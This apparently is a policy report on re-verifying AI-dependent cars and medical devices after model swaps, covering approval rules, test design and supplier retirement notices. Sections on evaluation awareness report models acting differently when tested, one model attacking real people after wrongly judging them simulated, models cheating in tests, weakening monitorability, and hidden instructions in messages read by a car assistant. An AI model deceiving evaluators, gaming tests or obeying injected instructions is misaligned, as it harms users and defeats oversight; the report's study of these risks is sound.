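In November 2026, RDW announced that it had approved several changes to the system. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla had requested them. The most important concerned the speed offset, a setting that lets the driver choose how far the car may exceed the speed limit. The maximum fell from 50% to 10%, so in a 50 km/h zone the car may now do 55 km/h instead of 75. The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts. At the same time, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

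The most detailed account of RDW's reasoning is second-hand, from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how the system works or how the car drives, and would have no unexpected effects. The original approval still applied under the same conditions, so RDW didn't need to amend it. RDW informed the nine other EU countries that had accepted its approval by then, and Tesla could send the update to cars over the air.

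So an authority can assess a change without the change appearing in the approval document. RDW's decision also reached drivers in ten countries, which is efficient but means that a mistake by RDW would spread just as easily. In June, the Finnish authority Traficom (2026) was examining how safe the system would be in Finnish conditions. A retrained model that drove well in the Netherlands could do worse on snow, so the countries that accepted the approval have a reason to ask for more than notice of a change.

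The November decision is a poor guide to how RDW would treat a new driving model. Lowering a speed cap is a small change that anyone can check on a test track, and it can hardly make the car more aggressive. Retraining, however, could change how the car behaves at every junction. RDW's two published explanations of the approval describe how it examined the first version, but they give no criteria for deciding when a retrained version needs another examination.

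The speed offset is also an example of alignment-relevant behaviour in a car, since it determines how the system treats a legal limit when its driver wants to go faster. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, asked governments to reject two of the system's speed functions. RDW had approved the 50% setting after 18 months of tests, so any fault lay in its decision to accept the setting rather than in a failure to detect it.

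The system may change again before the EU decides. A committee of member states could vote on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026), and approval needs at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and that everyone involved still thought technical changes were necessary before release across the EU. Any version the committee approves will differ in several respects from the one RDW spent 18 months testing. If the proposal fails, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

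ETSC's *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* asked RDW which parts of Regulation 171 the system met without an exemption and whether the regulation's monitoring duties applied to it. RDW's monthly reporting requirement partly answers the second question. The first question matters for every later update, because a manufacturer can't judge whether a change affects an approved characteristic unless the exemptions and their conditions are precise. Much of the file is confidential, so other carmakers can't learn from it how RDW makes these distinctions.

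### Recalls in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are in use. RDW gives this as one reason European approval can't simply follow American experience. It adds that Teslas in the two markets run different software, so results from one version don't transfer directly to the other.

A maker in the United States can release a new driving model without prior approval. No federal standard sets a minimum for how well a neural network must drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can order a recall. If a maker finds a safety defect, it must report it and offer a free remedy. The law treats this as a recall even if the remedy is a software update that owners receive at home.

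The largest recall of this kind for a driving system began in December 2023 and covered 2,031,220 Teslas in the United States. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot, an older and simpler system than Full Self-Driving, since August 2021. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. The agency concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out an update with more prominent alerts and stricter checks on drivers.

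In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation, this time into whether the update was good enough. Cars with the new software had crashed, and the agency's own preliminary tests had raised concerns. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Nobody had required Tesla to show before release that the update made drivers more attentive.

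Under the American system, a company that finds a dangerous fault in its driving model can correct it in every car within days, without waiting for an authority to decide whether the approval still holds. But a bad update can reach every car just as fast, and the regulator may need years to establish a defect. The Autopilot investigation had lasted more than two years when the recall began. In that time, a company that retrains its model every month would have replaced it over 25 times, and investigators would have been studying crashes from many different versions.

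### China's filing and approval rules

China regulates updates both before release and through recalls. Since 2022, carmakers have had to file over-the-air updates with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. An update that changes the vehicle's approved technical parameters also requires a change to its market authorisation, and updates to automated driving functions need the ministry's approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened these rules and warned companies not to use frequent updates to finish products they had released too early. A carmaker that fixes a defect with an update must also file a recall. A mandatory national standard similar to Regulation 156 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

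Filing gives the Chinese authorities a list of updates before drivers receive them, which European authorities don't routinely get. But the Chinese authorities still rely on the maker's description of each change. A filing could accurately describe the roundabout update as "improved comfort in urban traffic" without mentioning three-second gaps.

### When does a cabin assistant come under vehicle approval?

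Many cars now have a voice assistant that runs on a language model from an outside supplier. Volkswagen, for example, added ChatGPT to its assistant in 2024 and said the model would have no access to vehicle data. An assistant that only answers questions about history or restaurants affects no approved characteristic, so replacing its model needs no review under the type approval rules. The supplier's documentation duties under the EU AI Act still apply.

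The position changes as the assistant gains control over the car:

| What the assistant can do | Likely treatment of a model swap |
| --- | --- |
| Answer general questions | Outside vehicle approval |
| Set the temperature, music or destination | Usually outside, unless it distracts the driver or affects an approved function |
| Change the settings of an approved driving or warning system | The maker should assess whether the swap affects that system |
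| Interpret the road or choose manoeuvres for the driving system | Part of the approved driving function |

These categories follow from the logic of the regulations, which don't mention language models. The third category is the hardest to judge. The approved system may enforce its own limits, in which case the assistant can only request what a driver could select by hand. A new model might still make different requests within those limits.

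Tesla's speed offset now returns to zero at each start so that the driver has to choose it again. Suppose a carmaker with a similar setting lets its voice assistant adjust it, and a driver once told the assistant that he was always late for work. With the old model, the assistant adds extra speed only if he asks for it on that trip. The new model remembers preferences, so the assistant sets the maximum offset every morning without asking. The offset never exceeds the approved 10% and the driving software hasn't changed, but the reset no longer makes the driver choose.

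Regulation 156 might not apply to this swap, depending on where the assistant's model runs. The regulation defines software as part of an electronic control system and an update as a package that upgrades it. If the model is stored in the car, replacing it fits the definition, and the maker must check for effects on approved systems. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the swap changes nothing in the car and may not fit the definition. The maker could then learn of the swap from its customers, as could makers of medical devices that depend on a supplier's interface.

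A model update can also fall under vehicle approval through cybersecurity law. The VCA explains that UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to understand the risks their suppliers introduce and to pass security requirements on to them, for example through contracts. An assistant that reads messages aloud could encounter one with hidden instructions to unlock the doors. If a new model follows such instructions more readily than the old one did, the carmaker's risk assessment is out of date, wherever the model runs. The regulation covers attacks by outsiders, but not an assistant that complies too readily with its own driver's requests. The simplest protection against both is to give the assistant no access to safety settings, or to have the approved system ask the driver to confirm each change on a screen that the language model can't control.

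## How can behaviour be tested again after a model swap?

A product maker can run the old and new models on the same cases inside the finished product, compare the results case by case, and then release the new version gradually. This finds common changes in behaviour with fairly little effort. Rare failures take thousands of cases to find, and some alignment-relevant behaviour appears only in long conversations or in situations the test doesn't reproduce.

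NHS England tested a model swap in Safe Summarisation, its tool for condensing the notes from a hospital stay into a structured summary for a clinician to check. It replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works with developers to try out regulatory methods on real products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes NHS England's account of the test. NHS England was assessing its own product, and it used synthetic notes.

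### Set the pass marks first

Before seeing any output from the new model, the maker should write down what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept. NHS England set its criteria in advance. It wanted no measure to get significantly worse and expected significant improvements in completeness and groundedness (how well the notes support the summary). It also required a light clinical review to find no safety concerns.

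Completeness and conciseness improved, readability fell, and no other measure changed significantly. On a strict reading, the new model missed two of the criteria, because readability got worse and groundedness didn't improve. NHS England examined the readability scores and suggested that Sonnet 4.6 was putting more information into each summary. Some clinicians might prefer that, but a maker should decide before the test whether it would accept lower readability in exchange for more information.

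The criterion for groundedness should arguably have limited how much worse the replacement could be than the old model, as in the FDA's patient monitor example. A replacement can be safe without being better. A small test can find "no significant difference" even when the two models do differ.

NHS England also compared the two models on paper before running them. It noted that Sonnet 4.6 refuses far fewer harmless requests than the old model. Its summaries might therefore include material that the old model left out. NHS England recommended testing both models on notes about overdoses, self-harm and adverse events, and having clinicians review anything that only the new model extracted. It also recommended fixing the reasoning effort, so that a change in that setting wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the new model.

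The swap was considered much less risky because both models came from the same supplier. But a shared supplier is weak reassurance, since two of Google's models differed by more than 50 percentage points in Gray Swan's cheating tests.

### Compare the versions case by case

The maker should run the same cases through the old and new versions of the complete product, including its prompts, filters and document retrieval. It should also run the old version twice. If the old version's two runs disagree on 3% of cases and the new version disagrees with the old on 4%, most of the apparent change is noise.

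NHS England used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of two sets of scores. It can't detect negative flips that are offset by improvements elsewhere. If the score for one patient's summary falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the distribution is the same, but the first patient now has a poor summary.

Another of NHS England's methods is better suited to finding such changes. Clinicians helped produce 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software scores how closely the answers agree. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the score is zero. A maker could run this test on both versions and list every question that the old summary answers but the new one doesn't.

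Some of NHS England's scores came from a language model acting as a judge. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that such a judge isn't sufficient by itself. Safe Summarisation's change plan also allows NHS England to replace the judge. A maker that replaced the judge and the product's underlying model at once couldn't tell whether the product had changed or only the scoring. It should keep the old judge for the comparison and check any new judge separately against clinicians' ratings.

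Human reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote an answer. They should judge what a patient or doctor would do after reading it. Asking which answer they like better could reward flattery, since trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### How many cases are enough?

As in the UpDoc example, a maker that sees no failures in about 3,000 independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it sees one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials to support the same conclusion.

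A good model can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.03%, well within the limit, it has only about a 41% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The maker should set the number of trials and the permitted number of failures beforehand, rather than add cases until the result looks acceptable.

Detecting a difference between two versions takes another calculation. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials per version is roughly:

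n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 1% to 2%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

| Aim | Independent trials |
| --- | --- |
| Show a rate below 1%, with no failures seen | 300 |
| Show a rate below 0.1%, with no failures seen | 3,000 |
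| Show a rate below 0.01%, with no failures seen | 30,000 |
| Detect a rise from 10% to 20% | 200 per version |
| Detect a rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 per version |
| Detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 per version |

Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If the new model repeats all the old model's failures and adds an equal number of new ones, about 800 shared cases are enough to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. If the two models' failures are unrelated, sharing cases does not reduce the number needed.

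All of these figures assume independent trials, an assumption makers can easily break. Suppose a maker writes 150 scenarios and has software reword each one 20 times, giving 3,000 prompts. These prompts are not independent, because a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the other 19 too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per scenario and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, and the 3,000 prompts count as about 286 independent ones. A test with no failures then shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 24,000 prompts per version.

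Running one prompt many times has the same weakness. It measures how much the model's answers vary in that situation, but not how the model behaves in others. Testing new scenarios usually yields more information for the same money than rewording old ones.

### Test rare, serious failures separately

A random sample of ordinary use contains few of the most dangerous situations. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a patient who confidently asks for something harmful, such as a daily reminder to take methotrexate, 3,000 random conversations will include about three. A model that complies with half of these requests would still have a 22% chance of showing no failures in the sample.

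Writing 300 distinct cases of this kind is much more efficient. If the model passes them all, the maker can be 95% confident that it gives in less than 1% of the time in such situations, and so in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations overall. Random sampling would need 300,000 conversations to show the same. This method works only if the written cases resemble real patients and the estimate of one in 1,000 is about right. It also covers only dangers the maker has thought of.

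The maker should report results from targeted cases separately from results from easy ones. Ten dangerous answers in 300 targeted cases is a failure rate of 3.3%, but if the maker adds 3,000 easy cases to the total, the rate appears to fall to 0.3%.

### Release in stages and keep a way back

After these tests, the maker can run the new version on live requests without showing users its outputs (shadow mode), then release it to a few users or hospitals. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft on AI life cycles suggests a phased release across sites because patients, working practices and computer systems differ from those in the original tests.

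If a product has 10,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, that version will handle 3,000 in six days. These count as trials only if somebody checks them. The maker should also decide in advance which results would stop the release. Safe Summarisation's plan, for example, blocks a change that misses its thresholds, and it uses the same measures for routine monitoring and for approving changes.

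Users can help with monitoring, but they can't be relied on to notice every problem. Participants in the workshop described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* thought that lay users might not recognise when a product goes beyond its validated purpose. They suggested that health services and outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors", and wanted makers to tell users about important model updates. Clinicians who know that a model has recently changed are more likely to report odd behaviour.

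If the new version causes harm, the maker needs to restore the old one quickly. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this with GPT-4o, even though it owned the model. An outside maker can go back only while the supplier still offers the old version. If the maker wants two weeks in shadow mode, four weeks of staged release and another four with the old version in reserve, it must finish its earlier tests ten weeks before the retirement date. Once the old version is retired, the maker can only switch off the affected function or use a second model that it has already tested.

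### Why behaviour is harder to test than accuracy

Testing whether a model gives in to a patient takes many versions of the same question, because the result depends on how certain the patient sounds, how upset she is and what she has said before. Four degrees of certainty, three moods and five conversation lengths already make 60 versions. A question about the normal dose of methotrexate is simpler to test because it has one right answer, whoever asks.

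The maker has to count needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. A model that refuses every request about medicines will never set up a dangerous reminder, but it is useless to patients who need a safe one. The test set therefore needs harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

Short tests can also miss behaviour that develops over a long conversation. If a model has a 2% chance of giving in each time a patient insists, it will give in at least once in 18% of conversations where the patient insists ten times (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A test with one message per case would find only the 2% rate. In real models the rate may not be constant, and some might become less likely to give in as the conversation goes on, so the maker has to measure how the rate changes.

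Long conversations are awkward to compare because the maker can't replay them. A patient's second message responds to the old model's first answer and may make no sense after the new model's. Instead, the maker can hire actors or have another language model play the patient. A simulated patient may give up too soon or argue in unnaturally tidy sentences, which would make the measured failure rate unreliable. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy because both face the same simulated patient. Each conversation counts as one trial in the sample size, however many messages it contains.

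### When a model suspects a test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's investigations, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the most aware of their situation among the company's recent models. When Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during automated audits, it found evidence linking awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5.

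Suspicion wouldn't necessarily affect 43% of product tests, because alignment audits often put a model in an elaborate situation designed to tempt it, while a request to summarise a discharge letter looks the same in a test as on a ward. The figure also doesn't show whether the model's choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no indication of how, or how much, the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. The criticism is fair because a product maker needs to know whether the model would behave worse with real patients than in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

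A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during a British government cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated.

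For a product maker, a failed test counts even if the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, but a pass is weaker evidence if the cases were obviously artificial. The same doubt applies when comparing versions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A maker whose new model gave fewer unsafe replies than the old one could face the same question.

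Shadow mode makes it much harder for the new model to detect a test, because it receives real requests in the same form as the live model. It works best for tasks that need only one reply, because in a longer conversation the patient is still replying to the old model. To test conversations, the maker can base its cases on real ones, with the names removed and the spelling mistakes kept, and compare the results with a sample from the staged release. If the new version does much better in the test than in use, either it detects the test or the cases are too easy.

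A maker might also look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning, if the supplier provides it, but this is becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of models before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

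### What the Airlock found about drift and scope

Another Airlock product, TORTUS, shows how much a controlled test can differ from real use. It turns recorded consultations into clinical notes and letters, and its maker registers it in the lowest risk class because it is meant only to document what was said. The company tested one safeguard that removes invented content from the notes and another that blocks instructions that conflict with the product's purpose.

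The first safeguard cut the share of out-of-scope text segments by 86% in virtual tests (from 2.2% to 0.3%) and by 55% in real consultations (from 2.9% to 1.3%). The second safeguard worked well against deliberate attacks in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians rarely tried to manipulate the product. A maker therefore needs to test with attacks to check that a safeguard still works with the new model, and with real consultations to check whether it makes any difference to ordinary notes.

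MHRA reports signs of possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without the safeguards and 20% with them. These figures are consistent with the per-segment rates of 2.9% and 1.3% if a typical note has about 17 segments. The maker should choose which unit to count before the test, and the whole note is usually better because that is what a clinician signs.

The Airlock had less success finding a way to detect drift, a gradual change in performance. NHS England concluded that standard methods work poorly on language models and that there are no agreed signals or thresholds for action. The MHRA adds that a statistically detectable change may not matter clinically. Averages can also hide instability. One workshop discussed a cancer-detection tool that met its fixed pass mark, with about 91% sensitivity, but whose performance varied noticeably from week to week.

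The MHRA wants more detailed guidance on predetermined change control plans, and a draft UK law published in 2026 provides for them. The provisions cover only products that an approved body, the UK's equivalent of a notified body, must assess, so they would exclude TORTUS and Safe Summarisation, which NHS England intends to self-certify in the lowest risk class. The makers of these products can change models without an outside assessment, which makes their own tests more important.

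### Do the official documents name these behaviours?

The Airlock papers address some alignment-relevant behaviour. NHS England's comparison covers needless refusal and changes in how a model handles sensitive topics and interprets ambiguous instructions. TORTUS tested whether a model would obey instructions it should reject. But neither flattery nor deception appears in NHS England's list of factors or its pass criteria. The case studies are the developers' own work and not MHRA policy.

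The IMDRF draft contains most of the procedure described here, including acceptance criteria set in advance, attempts to provoke failures, silent testing, version control and a way to return to an earlier version. It advises makers to find out how often a supplier updates its model and how long the supplier will support it. For generative AI, it recommends watching for "emergent behaviours or unintended content generation". This is its closest reference to alignment-relevant behaviour, and it doesn't mention flattery, deception or needless refusal.

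The draft's suggested measurements have the same gap. They include accuracy, several related scores and, for language models, perplexity (how uncertain a model is about the next word) and coherence. A fluent, well-organised reply that agrees to daily methotrexate could score well on both perplexity and coherence. By its own description, the draft is neither regulation nor guidance, so even a clearer list wouldn't oblige anyone to run the tests, but it would give makers and assessors a common starting point.

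### Could narrow design and output checks replace these tests?

A product maker might reply that it doesn't need to test the model's character if the product tightly limits what the model can do. UpDoc, for example, uses fixed rules to set the insulin dose. If a model can only pass on a blood sugar reading, and the patient has to confirm the number on screen, it hardly matters how agreeable the model is. An ordinary accuracy test would be enough, as long as it included unclear and contradictory messages.

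The argument is much weaker for products that produce free text, because a narrow purpose limits what the maker claims for the product but doesn't restrict what the model can write. TORTUS has a narrow purpose, yet a fifth of its real notes showed signs of out-of-scope content with the safeguards switched on.

Output checks also tend to miss omissions. Safe Summarisation first extracts quotations from the notes, and its software checks that each one matches the original text. This should catch invented quotations. But if the model declines to extract a passage about self-harm, the remaining quotations still match and the check passes.

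A check may also work less well with the new model. For example, both models might give unsafe advice in 1% of cases, but a filter designed around the old model's wording might catch 95% of the old model's unsafe answers and only 60% of the new one's. The share of cases in which unsafe advice reaches patients would rise eightfold, from 0.05% to 0.4%, although the new model gives unsafe advice no more often. The maker therefore has to test the filter and the model together after every swap.

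The last check is often a person, and this check can also weaken. About 99% of the content in TORTUS's real notes was accurate, and MHRA warns that clinicians may check a product's output less carefully as they come to trust it. The regulator suggests monitoring how long they spend reviewing and how much they edit. If a new model makes fewer but less obvious mistakes, reviewers who have already stopped looking closely could miss them.

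Narrow design still helps because it reduces the number of behaviours a maker has to test. If a product only extracts readings, it might be enough for the maker to test it on a few hundred difficult messages and check the confirmation screen after a swap. An assistant that discusses treatment with patients also needs tests with long conversations and insistent patients, followed by a staged release.

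## Who must re-verify the product after a model swap?

Under all the rules described so far, the product maker is responsible for retesting the product. A regulator or notified body has to approve some swaps, but it mostly reviews evidence the maker has produced. The rules are less clear about who is responsible for noticing the change. No rule expressly requires a supplier to announce every change to a model on its own servers, and none specifies how often the maker should check for changes.

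### Who notices, tests and approves

| Rules | Who must notice the change | Who tests | Who approves | Do the rules name alignment-relevant behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA, 510(k) devices | Maker, partly through agreements with suppliers | Maker | FDA, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no authorised plan covers it | No, but the 2026 discussion paper lists some |
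| EU medical device law | Maker | Maker | Notified body, depending on risk class and contract | No |
| EU AI Act (medical devices from August 2028) | Maker, with documentation from the supplier | Maker | Notified body, after a substantial modification | Not for products; the code of practice for model suppliers covers manipulation and loss of control |
| British medical device law | Maker | Maker | Approved body, for significant changes to devices above the lowest class | No |
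| UN vehicle regulations | Carmaker | Carmaker, sometimes the authority | Approval authority, if the change affects an approval | No |
| US vehicle law | Carmaker | Carmaker | Nobody before release | No |

In Britain, the maker must assess each update before releasing it, according to the MHRA's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment*. If the change is significant, the maker must also wait for its approved body to ratify it. One of the MHRA's examples of a significant change is software that starts making a decision by itself that used to need the user's input. A model swap could cause this by accident, for example if the old model asked patients to confirm an unclear reading and the new one records its best guess.

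In some situations, nobody has a clear duty to re-verify the product. UN Regulation 156 may not require a carmaker to check a cabin assistant when the supplier replaces its model on the supplier's own servers. In CERRE's hospital example, two makers each follow the rules, but neither has to test how their products work together after one product changes.

### The product maker or the model supplier?

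The best argument for making the product maker responsible for re-verification is that the maker knows what the product relies on. Only the maker of the medication assistant can say whether anything besides the model would block a dangerous reminder. The maker also writes the prompts and filters, and it can hold back a release that fails its tests.

The suppliers favour this division too. OpenAI tells customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, response time and cost before switching. Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the old model's retirement date. Microsoft, which sells access to many companies' models through its Foundry platform, suggests adjusting prompts and fine-tuning "to match prior accuracy". None of this advice covers flattery or needless refusal, so a maker that followed it fully could still approve the assistant that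 sets up the dangerous reminder.

However, the maker has a conflict of interest. When the old model shuts down, the product stops earning money unless it passes verification with the new one, and the maker usually decides for itself whether the swap is minor. Liability gives the maker a reason to be careful, but it applies only after someone has been hurt.

The maker should at least own the tools it uses to test the product. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation dashboard and its storage for customers' prompts on 30 November 2026. GPT-5 was due to shut down 11 days later. A maker that relied on all three had to move its tests and prompts just when it needed them to compare GPT-5 with its replacement.

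The provider groups' argument for holding developers accountable has some merit if "developers" means model suppliers. The supplier can run both versions side by side with full access to the weights and training records, and one good test could serve hundreds of product makers. The supplier is also the only company that can postpone the change.

But a supplier can't tell how much a particular device depends on the behaviour the supplier measures. It could report that a new model gives in to confident users in 3% of cases, up from 1%. That hardly matters for a tool that writes headings, but it could be grounds for refusing the swap in the medication assistant. Suppliers also profit when customers move to newer models, and medical devices may be a tiny part of their business.

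It would make sense for the supplier to measure general behaviour and report what has changed, and for the maker to work out how the change affects its product. The EU's Article 25 agreements could require such reports, but only if the two companies include that requirement.

### What regulators and notified bodies can add

A regulator can refuse a swap, but it can't make the supplier keep the old model running. If the supplier retires the old model before the review ends, the maker has to switch off the product or use an unapproved model.

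A regulator's main advantage is that it sees many products. If three makers report that the same new model plays down symptoms, the regulator can warn the others, whereas makers have little reason to share such findings with competitors. A notified body sees fewer products. The makers it assesses also pay its fees, which gives it some reason to be lenient, although its liability and the risk of losing its designation encourage it to be strict.

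Assessors' capacity is a serious problem because retiring a model affects every product built on it at once. If 200 devices depend on the same version and each swap needs approval, assessors would receive 200 applications with the same deadline. In the EU, weeks spent in that queue wouldn't count towards the 90-day limit.

Outside review is therefore most valuable for products that rely on the model's behaviour as a safeguard. TÜV-Verband is right to defend independent checks for these products. For narrower products, the maker's own tests and a later audit may be enough.

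### What hospitals and other operators must do

An operator knows how people use the product in practice but has almost no access to the model. It usually can't prevent a model swap, though it can stop using the product.

According to guidance from Britain's NHS, an organisation that only adopts a device has no duties under device law when the device changes. In England and Wales, it must still follow DCB0160, a clinical risk management standard, and may need to reassess the device's safety after a significant change. The guidance advises adopters to agree with the developer beforehand on how to manage changes without losing use of the device. They should also tell the developer if they start using it for different patients or in a different way, since the developer may then need a new approval.

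American hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death, and must tell the manufacturer when one may have caused a serious injury. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to monitor them and report risks. Operators can't meet these monitoring and reporting duties well if nobody tells them that the model has changed.

A hospital, unlike a private motorist, could do a limited check before an update goes live, perhaps by running 50 of its own past cases through the new version. If it found no failures, it could rule out a failure rate above about 6% with 95% confidence (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The check would catch a new model that often misreads the hospital's local abbreviations, but it would almost certainly miss a rare and dangerous fault.

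### Could independent evaluators do the work?

Evaluators such as AISI and Gray Swan can compare models from different suppliers using the same method, which no supplier or product maker is well placed to do. None of the rules above requires a product maker to use such an evaluator.

An evaluator could keep a set of conversations with confident but misinformed patients, test each new model on it within days of release, and publish the failure rates. A maker could then rule out the worst candidates before spending money on its own tests. The set would have to stay private, because a supplier that trained on the conversations could score well even if its model still failed with other misinformed patients.

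Such results would still describe only the bare model. An evaluator wouldn't know a device's prompts, filters or patients unless the maker shared them. It also can't block a release, and its independence depends on who funds it. Some of Gray Swan's customers are AI developers, while AISI is publicly funded and chooses its subjects according to government priorities. Evaluators could save makers much repeated work, but they can't take over the duty to check the finished product.

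### How much notice do suppliers give?

The maker needs access to both models for long enough to compare them properly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish minimum notice periods, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists the periods for Amazon's Bedrock platform. Google announces changes to its Gemini API in its release notes.

| Supplier or platform | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
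| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 for specialised ones; previews may get only 2 weeks | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fail |
| Google's Gemini API | In autumn 2026, from none to 29 days for several models | Often go to a newer model |
| Microsoft Foundry | At least 60 days; the date is usually fixed at launch, 18 months ahead | Fail, unless an automatic upgrade has moved the customer |
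| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days | Fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the supplier |

OpenAI doesn't always give six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the announcement gives no reason. A thread on OpenAI's community forum describes the shutdown as "without required notice".

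Google's practice is riskier for a certified product, because a request for a retired model doesn't always return an error. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that cheated in 62.8% of runs in Gray Swan's tests. The older model had been out for eight weeks, and the release notes contain no earlier warning. Products that requested version 3.7 by name received the new model without an error to alert their makers.

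Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists more such changes. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and, with two weeks' notice, will redirect requests for Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Google warns that Carbon may reason for longer on complex tasks, so a device that stops waiting after a few seconds could lose some answers. On Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, a request to a retired model typically fails instead.

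Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments move to a new model version when it becomes the default, move when the old one retires, or refuse automatic upgrades, in which case the service stops when the old version retires. A maker of a certified product should normally refuse automatic upgrades, because it will notice an outage but might not notice a switch to an unreviewed model. In March 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. In eight regions, GPT-5.1 had not been available on standard deployments before, so customers couldn't have tested it in that setup.

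The retirement date can also depend on where the maker buys access. OpenAI will keep one of those GPT-4o versions running until January 2027, more than nine months after Microsoft retired it on standard deployments.

Sometimes a replacement model exists but the maker can't use it. In a Google forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app says the app must process its data in Canada, but the recommended replacements seemed to be available only through global, US or EU services. The developer also found two different retirement dates, one in Google's email and one in its documentation.

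### When must the product maker start?

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. Suppose a medical device uses this model and replacing it needs outside approval. The maker allows 60 days to test the new model and write the approval file, 28 days for a staged release after approval, and another 28 days with the old version kept as a backup.

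UpDoc's clearance, which took 85 days from submission, is a single benchmark for the American review. UpDoc was a new device, so reviewing a changed one could take more or less time. For the European review, the maker can use the EU's time limits, which total 140 days, not counting interruptions, but won't apply until February 2027.

| Step | United States, at UpDoc's speed | EU, at the 140-day limit |
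| --- | --- | --- |
| Start testing and documentation | 5 July 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| Submit the change | 3 September 2026 | 10 July 2026 |
| Anthropic announces the retirement | 23 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Receive approval and begin staged release | 27 November 2026 | 27 November 2026 |
| Finish the release | 25 December 2026 | 25 December 2026 |
| Old model retires | 22 January 2027 | 22 January 2027 |

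For the United States, the maker would have had to start 141 days before the announcement, and for the EU, 196 days before it. If the notified body stopped the clock five times for three weeks each, the EU start would move back to 26 January 2026, less than three months after the date in the model's name.

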